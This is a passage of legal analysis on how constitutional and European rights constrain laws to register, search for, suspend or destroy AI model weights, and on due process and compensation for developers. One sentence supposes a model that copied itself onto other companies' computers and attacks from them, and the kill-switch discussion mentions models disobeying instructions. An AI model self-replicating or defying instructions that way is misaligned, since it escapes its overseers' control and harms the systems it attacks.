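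In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit distinguished two 2024 decisions in which it had ruled against California laws. One law made online businesses give their opinion on how their services might harm children, and the other made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. Both laws required companies to express a view on a contested political question. The judges would have preferred to reserve strict scrutiny for filings of that kind, but they left the question open because Oregon's law passed the test for commercial speech.

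A duty to inform the public is more open to a free speech challenge than a duty to file with an agency. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to post a summary of their training data on their websites, and xAI sued to block it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to block the law in March. He classed the summary as commercial speech because it helps customers choose between models, and applied intermediate scrutiny, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later.

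The same court had ruled on California's climate disclosure laws on 9 November. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies must still report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court held that it was probably unconstitutional to make them also report emissions by suppliers and customers, which they would often have to estimate. It held the same about requiring them to publish forecasts of climate risk, which it thought would force companies to make value judgements on a contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, but it gives a fairly good idea of which parts of an AI register would be constitutional.

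| What the register asks for | Closest comparison | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's name, addresses and owners | Sales figures in Oregon's drug filings | Valid |
| Training compute, hashes and storage sites | A company's own emissions | Probably valid |
| Copies that strangers have downloaded | Emissions by suppliers and customers | Doubtful if the developer has to estimate |
| Opinion on whether a model could cause a catastrophe | Forecasts of climate risk | Most likely to fail |

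The last row could pose a problem for New York's requirement that large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state could reply that it asks only about assessments the developer has already made, and that the office keeps them confidential. Confidentiality was not enough to protect California's requirement for child-safety reports, so drafters would do better to require test results than opinions about what the results mean.

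The Supreme Court may change these rules. The drug makers have asked it to hear the Oregon case, and SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* lists the standard of review for government reporting requirements among the questions in the case. Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports that the justices have asked for the federal government's opinion. In a brief filed in March, xAI (2026) argued that compelled speech should typically face strict scrutiny. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports relaxed review for laws that give customers accurate information about products. The justices could tighten the rules for public statements, but they are unlikely to apply strict scrutiny to every filing, because that would call into question the requirement to file tax returns.

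A register of people who download models would raise a different problem, because it could deter people from downloading them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to return a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Returning the card identified them to the government as readers of that material, which probably discouraged many of them. A person who has to register before downloading a politically controversial model could make the same objection.

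### Searching for copies

Private holders have a more practical objection:

1. Officials normally need a warrant to search a home, a computer or a private cloud account, and a judge may issue one only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime in that place.
2. Most private copies of an open-weight model are on computers whose owners have given officials no such reason.
3. Officials therefore cannot lawfully search for most of the copies.

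The conclusion is largely correct, although officials can still search particular people, starting with a hosting site's download records. The Supreme Court has long held that people have little constitutional protection for records they leave with a business, but in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it required a warrant for a week of mobile-phone location data. A record of one download reveals far less about a person than a week of movements, so officials could probably get it without a warrant, though privacy statutes may require a court order. Getting someone's full download history without a warrant would be harder to justify.

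A download record may not be enough for a warrant to search the person's home. In 1997 the Ninth Circuit allowed a search based on ten-month-old downloads of child abuse images, because collectors rarely throw such images away. People often try a free model for an evening and delete it to save space, so an old download is much weaker evidence that they still have it. Warrant applications would also take time. If each took ten hours, applying for warrants for the 10,000 assumed holders of GLM-5.3 would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of one official's work.

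Cloud companies could scan their customers' files for the banned model's hash much faster. But if a statute ordered them to scan every account, courts would probably treat them as government agents searching without warrants. Federal law on child abuse images avoids this problem by requiring companies to report the images they find, but not to look for them. A law on banned models could do the same, but would then depend on companies choosing to scan.

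Officials have more freedom to inspect businesses. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections in closely regulated industries if the inspections are necessary and the statute limits when and how officials may carry them out. The Court has recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) shows how hard it is to add another industry to those treated as closely regulated. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details and show the records to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court assumed for the purposes of the case that the city could make hotels keep the records, but held that an owner must have a chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before being punished for refusing to show them. It also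 held that hotels were not closely regulated, even though they needed licences and had to follow health rules.

Frontier developers are arguably more dangerous than hotels, but they have a much shorter history of regulation, so a legislature shouldn't assume that the exception for closely regulated industries covers them. The legislature could require a developer to freeze its custody record and stop all transfers as soon as an inspector arrives, then give it 48 hours to challenge the inspection in front of a judge. *Patel* similarly lets police guard a hotel's records until the hearing if they suspect tampering.

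An inspector can get an administrative warrant for a surprise visit without telling the company first. The warrant does not require evidence of a crime if the inspector is following a neutral plan, such as visiting each registered developer once a year. Officials can feasibly inspect a dozen companies this way, but they gain no general power to enter the homes of hobbyists who run models.

### Registering a banned model

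Suppose a legislature bans the possession of a model and also requires everyone who has a copy to register it. A person who keeps a copy could refuse on these grounds:

1. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to make people give testimony that could help convict them.
2. Registering the copy would tell the government that the person has committed the crime of possessing it.
3. The government therefore cannot punish the person for failing to register.

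The Supreme Court accepted a self-incrimination objection to registration in *Haynes v. United States* (1968). The National Firearms Act required people to register weapons such as machine guns and sawn-off shotguns, but it exempted those who had obtained them lawfully. Registering therefore amounted to a confession, because the duty applied mainly to people who had broken the law. The Court held that Haynes could not be convicted of failing to register his weapon or of possessing an unregistered one.

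Congress rewrote the law later that year. The person transferring a weapon now had to register it to the recipient beforehand, and someone who already held one illegally no longer had to register it. Prosecutors could not use the information in a registration to prove an earlier or simultaneous offence. The Court upheld the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about unregistered hand grenades. It rejected the argument that registration might incriminate people in crimes they had yet to commit.

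*Haynes* would protect the holder of a banned model from a charge of failing to register it, but not from a charge of possessing it if prosecutors could prove possession by other means. To avoid *Haynes*, a legislature could follow the law in *Freed* and make developers and hosts register each recipient before sending the weights. This would work for a model supplied under contract to twenty banks, but it would do little about a file that strangers share over BitTorrent, since none of them would register the transfer.

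People who downloaded a model before the ban need a different rule. Congress gave gun owners a 30-day amnesty in 1968, and a law on models could similarly let holders register or delete their copies without risking prosecution. The protection should cover any sworn statement about deletion, because anyone who swears they deleted a banned model is admitting they had it.

Corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination, so an employee in charge of a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate that employee. The privilege mainly matters for individuals, including those who keep a copy of a model on an encrypted drive. Courts disagree about whether officials can make a suspect reveal a password. New Jersey's supreme court has allowed this and Pennsylvania's has refused, so the outcome may depend on where the holder lives.

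### The fear of confiscation

The reasoning behind the fear that kept some New York gun owners from registering applies equally to AI models. If the government knows who has a model, taking it away becomes easier, and a future government is more likely to do it. On this view, people who want to keep their models should oppose even a harmless register.

The argument has some historical support. New York City began registering rifles and shotguns in 1967 and banned many semi-automatic ones in 1991. The police then used their records to tell owners to surrender the banned guns, disable them or take them out of the city. Congress had acted on the same fear in 1986 by barring the federal government from setting up a general register of guns and their owners.

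Supporters of a register designed for destruction orders can't honestly deny that it is meant to be used that way. They can reply that the names of the leading developers are already public, so listing them adds little danger. Private holders have more reason to fear being listed, and a register would miss the most dangerous of them anyway. A legislature should therefore leave private holders off the register and require court approval before officials use an entry to order destruction.

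Montana has responded to such fears with a Right to Compute Act, which its governor signed on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which supports such laws, describes it as the first in the world. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), state limits on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) defines such an interest as one of the highest order that less restrictive measures cannot achieve.

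A state order to erase a model from someone's home computer would have to meet this test, whether or not weights are speech. Montana could probably justify an order against a model that helps people make pathogens, but would struggle to justify one against a model only because its training used more than a set amount of compute. The act does not bind the federal government, whose valid laws override state law. Montana's legislature could repeal the act, or it could outlaw possession of a particular model, which would let the state argue that owning it no longer serves a "lawful purpose".

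### How European courts would decide

The European Convention on Human Rights protects expression and private life, but lets governments restrict both if the restriction has a clear legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate. A European judge would therefore focus less on whether weights are speech than on how dangerous the model is and whether a milder measure would work. An order to erase a model would be hard to defend if suspending it or sealing the weights would remove the danger.

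The European Court of Human Rights applies similar reasoning to the other objections. It allows prior restraints but examines them with particular care. It can accept a warrantless inspection of business premises if a court can properly review the inspection afterwards. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), it held that prosecutors had violated a businessman's right to a fair trial by using answers that company inspectors had compelled him to give. A European regulator could still demand such answers to find copies of a model, but it should keep the answers out of any later prosecution of the person who gave them.

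## Objections from property and due process

Under the Fifth Amendment, the federal government may not deprive anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a fair hearing. It must also pay "just compensation" for private property that it takes for public use. The Fourteenth Amendment applies the same limits to the states.

A developer's unpublished weights are almost certainly property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects trade secrets that state law treats as property, and confidential weights fit that description. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the secret, so its claim would be weaker.

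### How much of a hearing a developer would get

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after deciding that he was no longer disabled. Its procedures gave him a summary of the evidence and a chance to answer in writing, but no hearing in person until after the payments had stopped. The Court held that this was enough. It weighed:

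- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard

Suppose a company spent $150 million on computing to train a model and earns $500 million a year from it. Suppose also that officials get 20 per cent of their orders wrong, and that a hearing beforehand would reduce this to 10 per cent. On average, the hearing would then save the company a tenth of what a mistaken order costs.

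| Order | Cost of a mistake | Average saving from a hearing | Public interest in acting first | Hearing probably due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day suspension | $7 million in revenue | $0.7 million | Strong while the model is running | Within days of the order |
| Six months in sealed custody | $250 million in revenue | $25 million | Strong until the weights are locked away | Within weeks of the seizure |
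| Erasure of the only copy | $275 million: $150 million to retrain, plus three months' revenue | $27.5 million | Weak if custody is possible | Before erasure |

Officials can probably order the suspension first and hear the company afterwards. By the time of *Mathews*, the Court had required a full evidentiary hearing before a temporary loss only once, in a 1970 case about welfare payments, because the recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited. A company with several products is in much less danger, though a start-up with one model could go bankrupt in weeks.

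Six months in custody costs this company nearly as much as erasure, even though it gets the weights back. A statute should therefore not treat custody as harmless just because a court can reverse it.

Erasure requires the most protection because a later hearing cannot undo it. The Court said in *Mathews* that it had consistently required some form of hearing before a person was finally deprived of property. It accepted a later hearing in that case partly because Eldridge would have received all his missed payments if he had won. A developer that won its case after erasure would have no model to recover, and it might be unable to train another because an order aimed at a dangerous ability would normally forbid that.

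The government can delay a hearing for national security reasons without removing the right to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the department's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. The procurement law the department used normally requires advance notice, but lets an agency postpone notice when the need is urgent. The court rejected Anthropic's due-process claim because the department had promptly explained its decision and then let the company contest it. The department can readmit Claude at any time, so the ruling would help the government defend suspending a model much more than erasing one.

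### Spoiled food and dangerous models

The government's best precedent for destroying property before a hearing is *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). In October 1906, city inspectors told the company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they believed had gone bad. A city ordinance let them destroy the poultry immediately. The company replied that the poultry was sound and would keep for three more months in cold storage, so there was plenty of time for a hearing.

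The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance. It questioned how the food could be kept in the warehouse during a long dispute, and thought that a guard would be expensive and might fail. It also noted that the owner could sue afterwards, and that the people who had destroyed the poultry would then have to prove to a jury that it was unfit to eat.

A regulator could argue that weights are harder to guard than barrels, because a thief can copy them without removing anything. This concern is serious while the weights are on a company's ordinary servers, but much smaller once custodians have encrypted them and divided the key. At the 1 per cent annual risk of theft used earlier, waiting three months for a court would add a risk of about 0.25 per cent. The Court's worry about guarding the food therefore gives little support for erasing a model already in sealed custody.

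The warehouse also warned that destroying the poultry would destroy the proof that it was sound. Requiring officials to prove their case partly solved that problem for food, since an inspector can describe rotten meat to a jury. But an expert may need to run a model to check a claim about what it can do. A lawsuit after the destruction also offers less protection now, because federal officials have broad immunity from personal claims and people can sue the United States only where Congress has agreed to it. A statute that postpones the hearing should therefore create a right to sue the government and put the burden of proof on the government.

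Officials could still use the emergency exception for some copies. If a model had copied itself onto other companies' computers and was attacking from them, officials could erase those copies immediately and keep one under seal, so that a court could later restore anything the developer had lost.

Destroying the last copy of a model is harder to justify unless nobody can secure it. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government owed oil companies nothing for depots in Manila that the US Army had destroyed as Japanese troops approached. An official who erased a hacking model while foreign spies were copying it could cite that case, but disconnecting the server would usually stop the copying just as well.

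The Chicago inspectors had also closed the entire warehouse until its operator gave up the 47 barrels, and the Court called the closure "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". A regulator that shut down all of a developer's services to obtain one model would make the same mistake.

### Whether the government must pay

In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that required owners to cut down red cedars infected with cedar rust if the trees stood within two miles of an apple orchard. Fischel (2004) explains in *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust* that the fungus damaged the apples but did not harm the cedars. The owners could ask a court to review the order and could keep the timber, but they received nothing for the value of the standing trees. The Court held that Virginia could destroy one kind of property to save another that mattered more to the public.

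A regulator would rely on this case because a dangerous model also mainly threatens people other than its owner. Two later decisions strengthened owners' position. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a man had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before the state banned building on them. The Supreme Court held that a state must pay when a rule removes all of a property's economic value, unless existing law already prohibited the use. However, the Court added that owners of personal property, meaning anything other than land and buildings, should expect that new rules might make their property worthless.

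*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limited that warning. The government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent in one year, to keep prices up. The Court held that physically taking raisins requires compensation just as taking land does. After *Horne*, a developer has a stronger claim to compensation if officials seize its weights than if they only forbid it to run them.

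The US bump-stock ban raised the question of whether the government must compensate owners it orders to destroy their property. Owners sued for compensation in 2019 and lost. In 2021 the Federal Circuit held that they had never had a right to keep the devices, because a valid interpretation of an existing law prohibited them. Judge Evan Wallach agreed with the result but, in a separate opinion reproduced by Fed Circuit Blog, relied instead on the government's general power to protect public safety. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling against the ban removed the basis for the majority's reasoning, and the trial court then reopened the case.

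Slide Fire, whose chief executive invented the modern bump stock, says it destroyed more than 85,000 of the devices worth $350 to $1,200 each, or $30 million to $102 million in total. The government argued that it had taken nothing because it had only told owners to destroy or surrender the devices. Judge Smith rejected that argument in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026). In *Lane v. United States*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas also let an owner's claim for compensation continue.

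Slide Fire's case is useful to developers for other reasons. Smith held that patents are property and that a rule can take intangible property by making it useless, which would help developers answer the objection that weights are only data. He also let the company try to recover what it had spent destroying the devices, because the rule was unlawful and the spending had saved the government money.

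Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the owner's allegations are true, and neither awarded any money. In 2020 the Fourth Circuit rejected a similar claim against Maryland's own ban, because owners did not have to hand their devices to the state or anyone else. A developer ordered to erase weights on its own servers would have a reasonable claim, but the law is unsettled.

The claim would be weaker if a valid statute had already banned the model's dangerous ability before training began. The government could then argue, following the Federal Circuit's 2021 reasoning, that the developer never had a right to keep such a model. When Congress banned new machine guns in 1986, it instead let owners keep the ones they already had, partly, according to Smith, to avoid a large compensation bill. Letting developers keep existing models would not be suitable for a model that could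 design a pathogen.

A suspension is much less likely to require payment. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building freeze around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. In such cases a judge considers the economic damage, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action. But Smith considered the bump-stock ban permanent because the government had designed it to be, even though a court later struck it down. A shutdown order with no expiry date could expose the government to the same argument.

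States can pay more than the federal Constitution requires. Bloomberg Law's *SWAT Team Property Damages Get Support From Fifth Circuit Judges* (2026) reports that a Texas woman won nearly $60,000 under the state constitution after police wrecked her home while looking for a fugitive. According to *Uno Reverse! CA5 Approves State Takings Remedy After Fifth Amendment Failed* (2026), the Fifth Circuit approved the award in May, although her federal claim had failed.

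### The case for and against paying a developer

The best argument for compensating developers is that if erasing a model makes everyone safer, taxpayers should share the loss instead of leaving it to one company's investors. A developer that trained the model lawfully, before any statute restricted it, has done nothing wrong. Compensation would also encourage developers to report dangerous models, because a developer that expects to lose a model as expensive as Grok 4 without payment has a strong reason not to report the danger.

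The best argument against payment is that a developer was never entitled to keep something that endangers other people. The developer chose to build the model, knew more about the risks than anyone else, and would have kept the profits if the model had been safe. Compensation would also act as free insurance. Suppose a $490 million model has a 10 per cent chance of turning out too dangerous to keep. Without compensation, the developer's expected loss is $49 million, so it has reason to spend a lot on reducing that chance. With full compensation, taxpayers bear that loss and the developer has much less reason to be careful.

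The argument against compensation is stronger when the developer could have foreseen the danger, and weaker when officials changed the rules after training. A statute could therefore require compensation if a court later finds the destruction order mistaken, or if the model met the published criteria when training began. A developer that hid test results or ignored the criteria would receive nothing. One that promptly reported an unexpected danger could recover half its training costs, which would reward reporting but still give developers a reason to be careful.

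The statute should also define how to calculate compensation. The Constitution normally entitles an owner to market value but not to lost profits, and the government could argue that a model nobody may lawfully run has no market value. Training cost, reduced as the model ages, would be easier to prove. If the $150 million model had an expected commercial life of two years and officials erased it after six months, the developer would receive $112.5 million.

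### Vague triggers

Due process also requires a law to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. Courts accept more vagueness in business regulations that carry fines than in laws that carry prison terms. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would therefore face a stricter test than the AI Kill Switch Act. But the Kill Switch Act also has vague parts, such as its reference to a model disobeying instructions in "another high-stakes context".

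The D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling shows how far a court may stretch a general term. The procurement law defines a "supply chain risk" as, among other things, the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. Anthropic had openly restricted what Claude would do and refused to drop its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The majority held that the department had ample support for finding a covered risk, while Judge Karen Henderson dissented. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology industry association, argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts. The concern is reasonable, because few companies would expect "sabotage" to cover terms in their own contracts.

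Published criteria would reduce this problem for destruction orders. For each dangerous ability, the regulator should publish the kind of test it uses, the baseline for comparison and the score that would justify an order. It can keep the questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass the test. A developer should also be able to ask before training whether a planned model would be covered, and to rely on the answer.

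### Secret orders

Chamberlain's *The Off Switch* (2026), a law firm's commentary, objects that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter without giving it formal findings to contest or a chance to fix the flaw first. Officials dispute that Anthropic had no such chance, saying they had asked it to pause the release. A written record of that request would have helped a court decide who was right.

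In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind-farm projects near a US Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, even though the case involved national security. A developer facing the destruction of its model should get at least the same protection. Its lawyers could also obtain security clearances and see the classified evidence on condition that they do not share it.

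The public needs less detail than the developer does. Just Security suggested that the department publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would resolve it and how likely other models were to have similar flaws. An authority could usually release this information within 30 days without explaining how to exploit the flaw.

A judge should approve an erasure before it happens, in a closed hearing if necessary, so that officials cannot rely on evidence that nobody outside the agency has examined. A suspension could begin without a judge's approval if it were limited to 30 days, as suggested earlier. Officials should also report every order to the legislature within a week, so that members can learn of secret orders while they are still in force.

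### Use against disfavoured companies

Anthropic's disputes with the Pentagon show how hard it is to tell whether officials are punishing a company. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked several measures against Anthropic. According to Chambers, she found that Anthropic was likely to succeed on three grounds, including due process. In her final ruling in August, she held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for refusing to drop its limits on military use, as Xinhua reported in *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026).

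A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the procurement law. It found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. The two courts reviewed different measures. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which went far beyond deciding what the department itself would use. Even so, the judges reached very different conclusions about the government's motives in what was basically the same dispute.

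A destruction statute should protect developers without requiring them to prove what an official was thinking. An independent technical panel could test the suspect model and its closest competitors without knowing which company made each. If three rival models performed equally well on the dangerous task, the authority would have to explain why it was acting against only one. Anthropic made a similar comparison after the June order, but a court would have more reason to trust results from a panel that neither side controlled.

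The panel's independence depends on who appoints and pays its members. A president who can dismiss them all at once could replace them with people who will give the answer the president wants. Fixed terms and appointments by several institutions would make this harder, but most experts on frontier models would still have financial ties to a developer.

### Customers

A model's customers will usually have no constitutional right to a hearing before the government orders the model destroyed. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a nursing home's residents had no right to a hearing before the government stopped funding the home, even though they might have to move. The government had acted against the home and affected the residents only indirectly. A court would probably treat customers of a hosted model the same way.

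Software firms that built their products on a banned model are also unlikely to receive compensation. Smith discusses a similar case, in which a company lost its contracts to screen airport passengers when the federal government took over the work after the September 11 attacks. The Federal Circuit held in 2008 that the government owed the company nothing, because the government had regulated airport security and had not targeted the contracts.

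A customer that holds its own copy of the weights is in a stronger position. If a bank has paid for a licence and fine-tuned the model on its own records, an order to erase that version directly affects the bank's property. The bank should get its own notice and hearing. Officials should not assume that the developer will represent the bank's interests, because the developer may want to settle quickly to save its other products.

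Chamberlain advises companies to identify which of their operations depend on a single model and to have a comparable alternative ready. This is sensible, but a hospital may need several weeks to test a replacement. A statute could let a judge preserve limited access for such users when the danger comes from the public service and not from them. It should also let customers submit evidence about the harm a shutdown would cause, which the developer may not know about.

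### A checklist for a draft destruction power

A legislator could ask these questions about any draft. The last column applies them to the U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act. That bill stops short of erasure, so it needs fewer safeguards than a destruction power would.

| Question | What a destruction power should provide | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer tell in advance what would trigger an order? | Published tests, baselines and scores, with rulings before training | Partly: it lists four kinds of incident, some of them vague |
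| Must officials try milder measures? | Erasure only if removing the ability or sealing the weights would not be enough | Yes: an order must be proportionate |
| Does the developer see the evidence? | Written reasons and all unclassified evidence, with the rest open to cleared lawyers | Not required |
| Who approves the order? | A judge, after a full hearing and before any erasure | The Secretary of Homeland Security; the company can go to court afterwards |
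| Does anyone independent check the technical claims? | A panel that tests the model and its competitors | No: the Secretary consults two other officials |
| When does the order end? | Suspension lapses after 30 days unless a court extends it; custody has regular reviews | No expiry date |
| Can a court undo a mistake? | One sealed copy remains until the appeals end | Yes: the company must preserve the weights |
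| Who outside the agency learns of it? | The legislature within a week; a public summary within 30 days | Congress receives a report, but the bill sets no deadline and does not require publication |
| What happens to customers? | Notice, time to switch where safe, and a hearing for those with their own copies | Notice where practicable; the rules must take account of disruption to critical infrastructure |
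| Who bears the loss? | Compensation for mistaken orders and for models that were lawful when trained | The bill does not provide for compensation |
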